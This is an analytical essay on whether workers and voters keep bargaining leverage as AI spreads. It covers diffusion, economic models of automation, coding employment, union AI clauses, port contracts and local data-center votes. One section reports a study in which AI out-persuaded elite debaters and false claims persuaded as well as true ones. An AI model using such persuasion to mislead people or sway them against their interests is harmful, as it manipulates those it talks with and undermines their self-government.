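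People who expect AI to spread slowly and people who expect it to spread quickly are probably each right about different barriers. A drug trial that has to follow patients for two years will take that long even if a very capable AI designed the drug. A law that requires a human judge stays in force until someone changes it. But some past delays came from the limits of the technology. A firm needs months to fit today's AI to its routines partly because the AI can't learn them as a new employee would. A much more capable system might learn them in a day from the firm's emails and meetings. Entrepreneurs could also start firms designed around AI, which wouldn't need to reorganize, and take customers from older firms.

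AI also reaches people through software they already have. ChatGPT didn't require new wiring in buildings, and a new feature can appear overnight in a program that millions use at work. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this removes a buffer, since people had years to get used to the internet before they could afford it at home. But they argue that people who have access to a tool don't necessarily use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day.

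Habits may slow adoption less than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose. In August 2025, OpenAI began choosing the model automatically for each question, and use of the thinking models rose sharply. Users didn't have to learn anything because the company chose for them, and employers could do the same for their staff.

Rivalry might push firms and states to drop their safeguards before institutions can adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such races have happened before and that governments know how to stop them. Steamboat operators and meatpackers once competed by neglecting safety, because most of the harm fell on other people, and the races ended when regulation made the companies bear the consequences. They see less danger of a race between countries, since a country that lets its hospitals use unsafe AI mainly harms its own patients. Countries did not race to build nuclear power stations as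 they did nuclear weapons.

This reply covers accidents better than power. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to the essay, accepts that AI spreads slowly where safety is at stake, but argues that Western countries can't risk slowing their defenses while adversaries speed up their attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. The omission matters here because one source of citizens' leverage is that armies need soldiers, who might refuse an order.

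### Can AI out-persuade trained people?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They argued that trained people are already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve. This prediction concerns votes more than jobs. If it is wrong, whoever controls the best AI might be able to talk citizens out of using the leverage they have.

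*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points. AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

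Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI remained more persuasive than the debaters it had beaten, even after they were coached with it. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced nearly 300 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The persuaders who made the most checkable claims also changed the most minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

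These results refute the idea that trained individuals are near the limit of persuasion, at least in text conversations between strangers. They also count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed rarely gives AI a decisive advantage outside activities like chess. They don't refute the prediction about self-interest, because people lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy in a survey. In the closest test of that prediction, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a similar test with £20 in 2025, pointing out that people often give to charity of their own accord.

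They were also most confident in their prediction about teams of people with simple software tools, but the debaters in the study wrote alone and couldn't paste in prepared text. Nobody in the study tried to persuade people to act against their own interests, such as getting a worker to give up her pension or a tenant to sign away his rights, so we don't yet know whether AI is better at that than trained people.

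The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. AI's effect on giving had disappeared too. A campaign would have to reach voters repeatedly, and few people will spend 14 minutes chatting with its AI unless someone pays them. This difficulty in reaching people limits diffusion even if AI's arguments improve, although campaigns reportedly already use AI to text back and forth with voters. The limit doesn't apply to a company whose chatbot people consult every day.

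### Does slowness preserve leverage or only delay its loss?

By itself, slow diffusion only delays the loss of leverage. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could gradually lose influence without a sudden leap in AI. A slow decline may be harder to resist because no single year gives people a reason to revolt. In the main example of Mohseni's bargaining model, people who can do no damage stay better off than before AI only while more than a third of output depends on them. Suppose half of output depends on them today. If that share fell by 10 percentage points a year, they would reach the threshold in 20 months. At 2 points a year, they would reach it in a little over eight years.

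The extra years are worth a lot if people use them. Britain must hold a general election at least every five years, so eight years would include at least one, and 20 months might include none. In eight years, a union could also negotiate several contracts, and courts could settle who pays when an AI system makes a mistake.

Slow adoption of AI would preserve citizens' leverage permanently only if dependence on their work stopped falling at some point. Narayanan and Kapoor think it might, because when machines take over a task, it becomes cheap, and people move on to tasks that machines can't yet do, including supervising the machines. But they don't claim to know what will follow the advanced AI they describe, and they compare themselves to people trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

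AI will also spread unevenly. Hospitals and courts have strong reasons to be cautious, while a security service that works in secret has fewer. A government could use AI to monitor every street camera years before it let AI treat patients or decide lawsuits. Its citizens could still strike and withhold taxes, but they would find it much harder to organize a protest without the police knowing.

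## Will human work remain a bottleneck that gives workers bargaining power?

Slow adoption only delays citizens' loss of leverage. Their leverage could last if some human work remained a bottleneck, because the people doing it could hold up a lot of other work by stopping. How much this would help ordinary citizens depends on whether machines can take over the bottlenecks and how many people would do the remaining work.

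### How one scarce task holds back output

Suppose ten lawyers prepare property contracts. Each contract takes an hour to draft and an hour to check, so in an eight-hour day they finish 40. If AI takes over the drafting, the lawyers can spend the whole day checking and finish 80. If the AI drafted a thousand times faster, they would still finish 80, because they can't check any more than that. Economists call tasks like these complements, because more of one is worth little without more of the other.

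Automation has given these lawyers more bargaining power, as long as clients want the extra contracts. If clients pay $300 a contract, an hour of a lawyer's work now brings in $300, up from $150, and the firm would lose 80 contracts in a one-day strike, up from 40. But if clients only want 40 contracts a day, the firm can dismiss five lawyers.

Lawyers' bargaining power depends partly on AI being unable to check contracts. Once AI can do an hour of a lawyer's contract checking for $50 of computing power, no firm has a reason to pay a lawyer more than $50 for that hour.

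### What happens if AI can do everything

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Restrepo assumes that AI will be able to do any job if it has enough computing power, and that the world's computing power will keep growing without limit. This includes even therapy, and also physical work, because AI can control machines. People may prefer a human therapist to an equally good machine, but Restrepo doubts they would insist on one if the machine matched the world's best therapists, knew the patient perfectly and was always available.

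Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Output can't keep growing unless bottleneck work grows too or becomes infinitely valuable. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods, advancing science and policing. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. Restrepo suggests hospitality, the arts, customer support and the work of judges as examples.

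In the model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, although people may work alongside it. Suppose only people repaired power lines. As the number of data centers grew, the shortage of repair workers would hold back everything else. An extra repair would become so valuable that it would be worth using AI to do it, even if that took enormous computing power.

From then on, people's work adds to what machines produce but no longer limits it. If all work is bottleneck work, the economy approaches this formula:

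**output = value of a unit of computing power × (total computing power + computing power needed to replace all workers)**

A worker's wage is the value of the computing power needed to replace that worker. If replacing a bookkeeper for an hour takes 50 units of computing power, and each unit could earn $1 elsewhere, the bookkeeper earns $50 an hour. The wage stays above zero because computing power has other uses, but it stops rising with the economy. People who do supplementary work that AI leaves to them earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise firms would automate their jobs.

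The labor share therefore approaches zero as computing power grows. Restrepo illustrates this with estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second, while all computers together might one day perform 10⁵⁴. The table shows the highest possible labor share these figures imply for a population of 8 billion once AI can do everything.

| Calculations per second by all computers | Labor share if a brain does 10¹⁵ | Labor share if a brain does 10¹⁸ |
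|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ (Restrepo's figure for today) | 99.99% | Almost 100% |
| 10²⁵ | 44% | 99.9% |
| 10²⁸ | 0.08% | 44% |
| 10⁵⁴ | Practically zero | Practically zero |

Labor's share of income could take a long time to collapse. Today's computers would have to become an estimated 8,000 to 8 million times as powerful to match all human brains, which would take 13 to 23 years if computing power doubled every year. The collapse would come sooner if AI needed less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

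Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more than before any automation. Some of them could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so in an efficient economy their work must be worth at least that much. But high wages wouldn't give them much leverage. Restrepo writes that today's economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, but in an AGI world "we would not be missed". His bottlenecks include policing and national security, which makes this worse for citizens, because needing human cooperation in those areas restrains a government.

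Some workers could have unusual power before their industry is fully automated. If only one human task remains, the people who do it can earn a large premium until inventors work out how to automate it.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question several of these steps in *Discussion*, a response to the paper. They point out that no amount of computing power could replace athletes, because fans care about human struggle. But this exception wouldn't help most workers, since the economy can grow without more sport. They also note that growth may need scarce materials such as rare earth minerals. Restrepo accepts that this would weaken the argument about the zone without AGI, because that zone would have to compete with machines for those materials.

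Two of Thompson and colleagues' objections to Restrepo's result matter more for leverage. The first is that he compares full automation with no automation, so his result doesn't show that workers would be better off than in today's partly automated economy. The second is that he assumes workers earn what they add to output, when the shareholders of AGI firms could become powerful enough to change how income is shared.

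They also think full automation could take much longer than the model suggests. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004, but by only 8% a year in 2008–2013. A study of computer vision estimated that human workers would remain cheaper for some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also cited the best AI score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, 16% compared with 62% for the average human, but later models have scored well above that human average.

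### Can people run out of work that only they can do?

Restrepo assumes that AI will eventually be able to do everything. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also consider a world where some tasks always remain out of reach. They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and suppose that machines can do harder tasks every year. Machines will then eventually be able to do every human task if there is a limit to how complex those tasks can be, as the brain's finite capacity suggests, but otherwise some tasks will always be left for people.

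They simulated four scenarios:

| Scenario | What happens to tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The fraction that only people can do shrinks by 1% a year and never reaches zero | They keep rising, while output grows about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Machines can do all of them after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | Machines can do all of them after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
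| Burst of automation | Machines quickly learn many of them, but some stay out of reach | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Wages can collapse while there are still tasks that no machine can do. When machines take over a task, the people who did it compete for the remaining work, and if too many compete for too few tasks, their labor is no longer scarce. If there are just enough machines to do as much work as the whole human workforce, labor stops being scarce when machines can do half of all tasks. With ten times as many machines, the threshold is about 91%. In an example with that many machines, total wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85%.

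Building more machines makes human work scarcer relative to machines, which is why wages recover in the last scenario. But machines need land and minerals, whose supply is fixed. When Korinek and Suh assume that these receive 10% of output, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario.

Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities, in response to the common objection that new technology has always created new jobs. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI, has to decide what result is needed, write a request, read the answer and judge whether it's good enough. People did all of these things before AI, so a machine that learned them could do the new job too.

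Nottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that high wages also give firms a reason to automate the remaining human work. The simulations leave this incentive out, because the pace of automation in them doesn't depend on wages. If a few repair workers could shut down every data center, their jobs would be an obvious target for automation.

### Evidence from programming

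Programming is a good place to look for lasting bottlenecks, because AI is especially good at it and few regulations protect the jobs. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering a product that someone will be accountable for. AI has taken over much of the building, but coding was only part of the job, and earlier studies found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time on it.

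Narayanan and Kapoor think people will keep making decisions and delivering products in software development, because both require a deep understanding of the software and the business. When AI can make a decision as well as a person, every competitor can use it, so firms need people for harder decisions. To deliver a product, a team has to make sure that it works and take responsibility if it doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor expect programmers to become more like crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting.

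They report that AI agents led to eight times as much code but only 30% more releases, which are finished versions for people to use, citing a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. That study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), found that agents that work alongside a developer raised the amount of code about eightfold but releases by only 20%. The 30% figure is for all AI tools combined, which raised the amount of code about 17-fold.

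Demirer and colleagues compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The effect was smaller at each stage closer to the finished product. With all tools combined, developers saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes, submitted 2.5 times as many for review and worked on 1.5 times as many projects.

One estimate puts the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, which means that neither replaces the other well. In a simple version of the formula behind this estimate, with both weighted equally, doubling AI's output raises total output by 21%. Even unlimited AI output raises the total by only 26% unless people also do more.

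The study supports the bottleneck argument for the tools developers had at the time, but it doesn't show that the bottleneck will last. The gains from one popular agent, Claude Code, rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model. Demirer and colleagues say future AI might write code that needs less review or take over later stages. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people still do the deciding and delivering for reasons other than AI's limitations. But Demirer told MIT Sloan that some bottlenecks are technical tasks AI isn't yet good at.

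Programming jobs have so far kept growing in number, but more slowly than before. In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto studied jobs that rely heavily on programming, which make up about 3.7% of US employment. These jobs grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and by about 1% a year afterwards. After allowing for slower growth in the industries that employ programmers, they estimate that growth is about 3 percentage points a year lower than before. The timing suggests that AI was the cause but doesn't prove it.

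Few layoffs seem to come from AI doing people's work. New York asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether automation is a cause. Narayanan and Kapoor found that, by late May 2026, only one company had said yes, accounting for 46 of about 25,000 lost jobs, though companies may underreport it. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large job cuts because they expected AI to help, but only 2% because they were already using it.

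The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) also reports fairly stable employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. But total employment can stay stable while the mix of people hired changes. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of young workers was falling relative to that of older ones in the most exposed occupations. Their August 2026 follow-up, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, put employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these jobs 19% below that of their peers. Firms can shrink by hiring fewer people, which avoids severance pay and keeps staff who know how things work. This may leave school leavers without any leverage even if experienced workers keep theirs for years.

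### Higher pay with less power

Workers' power to stop production depends on how much an employer loses when they refuse to work, so it doesn't always rise and fall with wages or the labor share.

In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) show how wages can rise while the labor share falls. The average hourly wage equals output per hour multiplied by the labor share. If automation raises output per hour from $50 to $80 and cuts the labor share from 60% to 50%, the wage rises from $30 to $40. Autor and Kausik estimate that the falling labor share accounted for about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They conclude that a further fall would raise average wages in all twelve rich countries they studied.

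These estimates describe economies that still needed most of their workers, so they are weak evidence about AGI. They also assume that firms compete and that technology causes any fall in the labor share. If the share falls because a few firms become powerful enough to overcharge customers or underpay staff, wages fall too.

Autor and Kausik don't discuss strikes, but an imaginary port shows why higher wages don't guarantee more leverage. The port employs 100 dockworkers before and after it installs automated cranes. In this simplified example, wages are its only cost.

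| Per day | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Containers moved | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Revenue | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Wage per worker | $600 | $900 |
| Labor share | 60% | 30% |
| Owners' profit on a normal day | $40,000 | $210,000 |
| Containers moved during a strike | 0 | 1,800 |
| Owners' profit during a strike | $0 | $180,000 |

The workers earn 50% more, but they have lost most of their bargaining power. A strike used to wipe out the owners' profit. Now the cranes keep moving 60% of the containers during a strike and the owners also save the wages, so they lose only a seventh of their profit and could hold out for months.

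Workers can also have a lot of bargaining power while earning a small share of income. If the cranes stopped whenever five technicians walked out, those technicians could shut down the port even though their wages were a tiny part of its income. Neither wages nor the labor share would measure their power.

### Creating new work and requiring people

Governments and firms can influence how much human work remains. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, want developers to build AI that makes human skills more valuable. They compare three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics:

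- One guides untrained people through every repair, so airlines no longer need to pay for a mechanic's expertise.
- Another helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults, but it also lets beginners compete with experienced colleagues.
- A third trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field that needs new skills.

According to Acemoglu and colleagues, only the creation of new tasks, as in the spacecraft example, is clearly good for workers. More than six in ten US workers in 2018 had jobs in specialties that didn't exist in 1940. But new work gives people bargaining power only if few others can do it. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, where new workers can learn the job quickly.

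Companies probably won't build enough of this kind of AI on their own. Acemoglu and colleagues think that leading firms expect to earn more by replacing expertise, and that AI researchers are too attached to the goal of building machines that surpass people at everything. Their proposals include changing a tax code that favors investment in machines, funding AI for health care and education, and giving workers more say.

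They argue that AI will usually be better at helping experts than at replacing them, because a tool can be useful without being reliable enough to work alone. That is a good reason to build such tools now, but it weakens as AI grows more reliable, and AGI could do many of the new tasks as soon as they appeared.

Laws can reserve work for people even when a machine could do it reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor want norms, liability and regulation to keep people accountable for what AI does. EU data protection law already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by machines. A rule that only a human judge may order an eviction turns supplementary work into a bottleneck, because a landlord can't replace the judge with more computing power.

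Such rules could become very costly. Korinek and Suh simulated a government that slows automation to keep wages growing after year 14 of their 20-year scenario. The government gives up little output at first but eventually almost everything the economy could have produced. They also expect that human judges would be hard to keep if machines were demonstrably fairer. A government could avoid much of the cost by protecting only a few jobs that check its own power, such as judge and police officer, but that would leave most workers unprotected.

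Requiring only a human signature may also protect very few jobs. Suppose a country takes 48,000 medical scans a day, and the law says that a radiologist must approve each one. If a proper review takes ten minutes, the country needs 1,000 radiologists working eight hours a day. If they glance at the AI's result for 30 seconds, it needs 50. To preserve real judgment, a rule therefore has to give people enough time and information to disagree with the AI.

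### How many workers would have this power?

Bottlenecks may give a small group enormous power and leave everyone else with very little. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model where workers differ in skill, a shrinking share of them can do the tasks that machines can't. Their incomes may grow without limit, while the wages of almost everyone else collapse. This result assumes that people can't learn the remaining skills, so good training could spread the gains. But if many people learned them, the skills would no longer be scarce.

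Acemoglu and colleagues compare air traffic controllers, who typically earn about $145,000 a year, with school crossing guards, who earn around $40,000. Safety depends on both, but almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard within three days, while a controller needs years of training. Even controllers can lose a strike. In 1981, President Ronald Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them for striking illegally, and supervisors and military controllers kept many planes flying.

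Workers with leverage also may not use it for anyone else. The port's owners could pay the five technicians $4,000 a day each. The total of $20,000 a day would be less than 7% of revenue and far cheaper than giving in to a strike on behalf of the whole town. The technicians might refuse the money out of loyalty to their neighbors, but the owners would need to win over only five people. The owners would also have a good reason to look for a machine that could do the repairs.

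Supplementary work could employ far more people, but most of them would have little leverage. If every waiter in a country went on strike, restaurants would lose money, but the government could carry on. Nurses and teachers might have more leverage if the public insisted on human care, because patients and parents would notice a strike at once. That leverage would depend on whether the government still had to listen to those patients and parents.

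## Can workers and voters use the leverage they have now to secure their position later?

Dockworkers who can close a port today may be easy to replace in ten years. If they expect this, they can bargain early, agreeing to work with new machines in exchange for rules, rights or property that will still protect them when the port no longer needs them. Voters can similarly set conditions for AI companies while those companies still need land, permits and electricity.

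### Why a good deal may not last

An employer or government may break its promise once workers or voters can do less to punish it. Suppose an insurance company wants its 1,000 claims handlers to help it introduce AI, and promises never to lay them off. At first the company still needs nearly all of them, so keeping the promise costs $5 million a year. Breaking it would set off a strike costing $40 million, so the company keeps its word. Ten years later, AI handles almost every claim. Keeping the promise now costs $60 million a year and a strike would cost only $2 million, so the company would save money by breaking it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, the poor of nineteenth-century Europe held out for the vote because they expected promises of money to be broken once they were less of a threat.

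The claims handlers could make their deal harder to undo. They could ask for money now, paid into a pension fund the company doesn't control, because it would be harder for the company to take money back than to stop paying it. They could insist that an outside arbitrator settle disputes, and keep control of something the company will go on needing, such as the right to use their recorded voices in its phone system. The deal would also be safer if breaking it would anger outsiders. For example, if a law required a person to review every rejected claim, policyholders as well as handlers would defend it.

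These protections work better against an employer than against a government. The government can seize the assets of a company that ignores a court order, but someone else would have to make the government obey one.

### AI clauses in union contracts

The Writers Guild of America, the Hollywood writers' union with more than 11,000 members, went on strike for five months in 2023, partly over AI. Under the contract it won, writers decide whether and how to use AI, and studios can't credit it as a writer or use it to get around minimum pay, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026). The Guild kept these terms in 2026 and gained a modest new one, described in The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*. Studios must tell the Guild when they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system,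 and the Guild can ask to discuss payment but has no veto.

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which has about 160,000 members, has a 2026 film and television contract that restricts "synthetic performers", characters that AI generates without copying a particular actor. RedShark News reports that a producer must show "significant additional value" before using one in place of a live actor, and that the contract includes an arbitration clause. Union leaders expect this to limit synthetic performers to a few unusual cases, but that will depend on what arbitrators accept as added value.

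After striking for nearly a year, video game actors won the right to withdraw consent for the use of their digital copies during future strikes, the Roosevelt Institute reports. This directly protects their leverage, because a studio could otherwise keep using the copies while the actors picketed. But the right only covers copies of real performers, so a studio might still replace striking actors with synthetic performers.

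Some unions have already enforced their AI clauses. Politico introduced AI reporting tools that made errors. Its unionized reporters took management to arbitration for not getting the union's permission, and management dismantled the tools. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* describes this case and reports that the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, has 85 to 90 contracts with AI provisions. At ZeniMax, a video game company that Microsoft owns, management must notify the union and negotiate before deploying new AI tools.

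Few workers have such protection. Unions represented about 16.5 million US workers in 2025, or 11.2%, and many of their contracts have no AI clause. Axios reports that unions represent 36% of workers in education and libraries, 4.4% in computer occupations and 1.1% in finance. Office work, law and finance are among the fields most exposed to AI, so unions are weakest in the fields where workers may need them soonest.

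The contracts also last only until 2030, the writers' until May 1 and the actors' until June 30. If AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028, as the AI Futures Project thinks it might, both unions will have to renegotiate with much less leverage than they had in 2026. Under US labor law, most terms stay in force after a contract expires until talks reach a deadlock, but employers generally don't have to take new disputes to arbitration.

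Workers who expect to lose leverage should want a long contract. But the studios asked the writers for a five-year contract, and the Guild agreed to four years instead of the usual three, according to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers' guild vote in favour of new contract*. Neither side seems to have bargained as though writers would soon be dispensable, though both may have had other reasons for their positions, such as avoiding another strike.

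### Automation at the ports

Dockworkers on the US east and Gulf coasts bargained over cranes and vehicles instead of software. In October 2024, about 45,000 of them closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. The strike ended with an agreement on pay, and the two sides agreed on automation the following January. The six-year contract raises wages by 62% and bars employers from building fully automated terminals. Employers may add semi-automated equipment but must provide union jobs along with it. The contract ends on September 30, 2030.

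The dockworkers had political as well as economic leverage. The strike began five weeks before a presidential election, and Joe Biden's administration pressed the employers to offer more. In December, President-elect Donald Trump publicly took the union's side on automation. A union whose strike did less damage might not have received this help.

An older deal at the same ports was meant to compensate workers for automation. Ships needed far fewer people to unload them once cargo came in containers, so in 1960 employers in New York agreed to pay a royalty on container cargo, and dockworkers still receive such payments. The royalty rises with the amount of cargo even if the number of jobs falls. But dockworkers have needed leverage to keep it. When employers tried to cap the payments in 2012, the union threatened to strike. The money also goes to people who still work on the docks, not to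 those the ports never hired.

### Local consent to data centers

Local voters can often refuse the data centers that AI companies need. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures about data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against data centers in all but one (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

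More than half of the ballot measures on data centers began as citizen initiatives (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Groups linked to the AI industry also spent millions on the wider elections, with little success (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). This is good evidence that ordinary voters can still defeat a rich industry. It is weaker evidence that they will use that power to protect their long-term position, since many were worried about electricity bills, water and pollution.

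Local restrictions differ in what they block and how long they last. The examples in the table come from Stanciuc, Ballotpedia, Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026) and Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026).

| Type of restriction | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause by a city council | Edmond, Oklahoma | The city accepts no applications to build or expand data centers until June 30, 2027 |
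| Size limit | Sunbury, Ohio | Nobody may build a data center that uses more than 25 megawatts |
| Ban in the city charter | Edgewater, Florida | The council can't lift the ban without another popular vote |
| Voter approval | Janesville, Wisconsin | Projects over $450 million on a former car factory site need a popular vote |
| Advisory vote | One community in New Jersey | Officials learn what voters want but may ignore it |

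Voters can also punish officials who ignore them. Residents of Piqua, Ohio, removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed Meta's planned data center, which would use up to 1.4 gigawatts. In Monterey Park, California, a developer withdrew a much smaller project after residents campaigned against it. Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* reports that the project would have paid the city about $5 million a year in tax.

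But a developer who loses in one town can build elsewhere. *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (Kump, 2026) describes a case in Boulder City, Nevada, where the planning commission voted 6 to 1 against a proposed data center in May 2026. In June, the federal government approved one on public land nearby, and in July the developer withdrew its application to the city. West Virginia has exempted certain data centers from local zoning and noise rules. Other projects go to places that want the money, such as a Louisiana parish where nearly a quarter of residents live in poverty and Meta has committed more than $50 billion.

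Before the November votes, local bans had done little to slow data center construction. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that only about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in areas with a ban or pause were likely to face delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Those figures exclude a statewide pause in Texas. Companies expected to open 38 gigawatts in 2027. Most of the bans applied to the wrong site, covered a permit the project didn't need, or came at the wrong time.

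Towns can undercut each other, like the interchangeable groups in Mohseni's bargaining model, but a state can hold out for more because developers have fewer alternatives to it. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, has promised to stop approvals until the legislature passes protections. Kump cites an estimate that the pause could affect up to 88.4 gigawatts of planned development, nearly 40 times what SemiAnalysis expected local bans to delay. Developers may never have built some of that anyway, and Hinojosa still has to carry out her promise.

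Companies could also build abroad, where American voters have no say over permits. OpenAI and its partners are already building a large data center in Abu Dhabi. But the US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022, so voters could still influence such projects through Congress. Blocking a data center at home while still allowing the chips to be exported would mainly move the jobs and tax revenue abroad.

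A town that accepts a data center on good terms may gain more lasting leverage than one that refuses it. Chang (2026) reports in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* that some communities have used pauses to negotiate benefits. Once the data center is built, its owner can't move it, so the town can threaten to raise local taxes, much as oil states took a larger share of the profits after foreign companies had drilled their wells. The owner has some protection because it can stop replacing the chips, which wear out or become obsolete within years. It can also ask for a tax exemption before it builds, and a town that grants one gives away much of its future leverage.

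### Bargaining over information

People also supply AI companies with writing, research and records of what they do. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that they bargain collectively over this information. Journalists, scientists and artists would pool the rights to use their work, and consumers could pool records of their conversations with chatbots. Representatives they trust would negotiate with AI companies over payment, reporting and what the companies may use the information for. Until they reached a deal, the groups would try to keep their information out of training data.

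Information is easy to copy, so a single seller usually has little bargaining power. Suppose ten newspapers cover mostly the same events, and an AI company would pay up to $100 million a year for current news. If one paper refuses to sell, the company loses only that paper's exclusive stories, worth perhaps $1 million. The ten papers can therefore get at most $10 million in total if they bargain separately, but they can ask for as much as $100 million if they all refuse together.

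Such a group is hard to hold together. If nine newspapers refuse, the tenth could supply most of the news by itself and might charge $80 million for it. The newspapers would need a binding agreement, but competition authorities may treat this as an illegal cartel. Vincent and colleagues therefore want regulators to state that such groups are legal. They also acknowledge that a labor cartel could itself become harmful.

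Withholding information is even harder if AI companies can get it without a license. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought. If other courts agree, an author who sells even one copy may have little ability to keep the book out of training. Also, nobody can remove a book from an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

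Vincent and colleagues argue that AI companies should want a deal because their models will get worse if people stop publishing new work. This is plausible for news, since a model can't work out who won yesterday's election from old articles. It is less convincing for mathematics and programming, where AI can practice on problems that a computer can check. The paper doesn't estimate how much worse models would get if people withheld their information, so it is hard to tell what price those people could demand.

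The people with the best bargaining position are probably those who know things nobody has written down, such as how a hospital ward copes when half its staff are sick. But an employer can often collect this knowledge from messages, recordings and work logs without asking for it. Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto argue in *Last Place in the AI-First Economy* that AI companies devalue workers' expertise while relying on the data those workers generate. Nurses who want to trade their knowledge for job guarantees would need a contract that limits such recording before the hospital has collected enough to do without them.

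## Can AI advisers give ordinary people the help that only the rich could buy?

A nurse who wants such a contract has to know what to ask for, while the hospital employs lawyers who negotiate for a living. People disputing a medical bill or fighting an eviction face the same disadvantage. Optimists claim that AI can give them expert advice for almost nothing, which would make them harder to ignore.

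Cheap advice can give people leverage by making their threats believable. Suppose a landlord wrongly keeps a tenant's $2,000 deposit, and a lawyer would charge her $3,000 to get it back. The landlord can ignore her letters because suing would cost her more than she could win. If AI helps her prepare the same case for $20 and a weekend's work, the landlord has a reason to pay before she sues.

US state courts receive about 20 million civil cases a year, and in an estimated 75% of them at least one party has no lawyer, according to Stanford University (2026). Some of these people lose their homes or wages without ever really taking part in the case.

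### People who sue without a lawyer

The best evidence on whether AI helps comes from US federal courts, which mostly hear cases about federal law and large disputes between residents of different states. People may sue without a lawyer ("pro se"), but the rules are demanding. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases involving someone without a lawyer was about 11% for almost two decades, but had reached 16.8% by the fiscal year that ended in September 2025.

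The number of these cases rose from an average of about 23,000 a year to more than 41,000. The number of cases in which everyone had a lawyer didn't fall, so most of the extra plaintiffs probably wouldn't have sued otherwise. The increase came mainly in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened. The number of patent cases and others that need long expert work barely changed.

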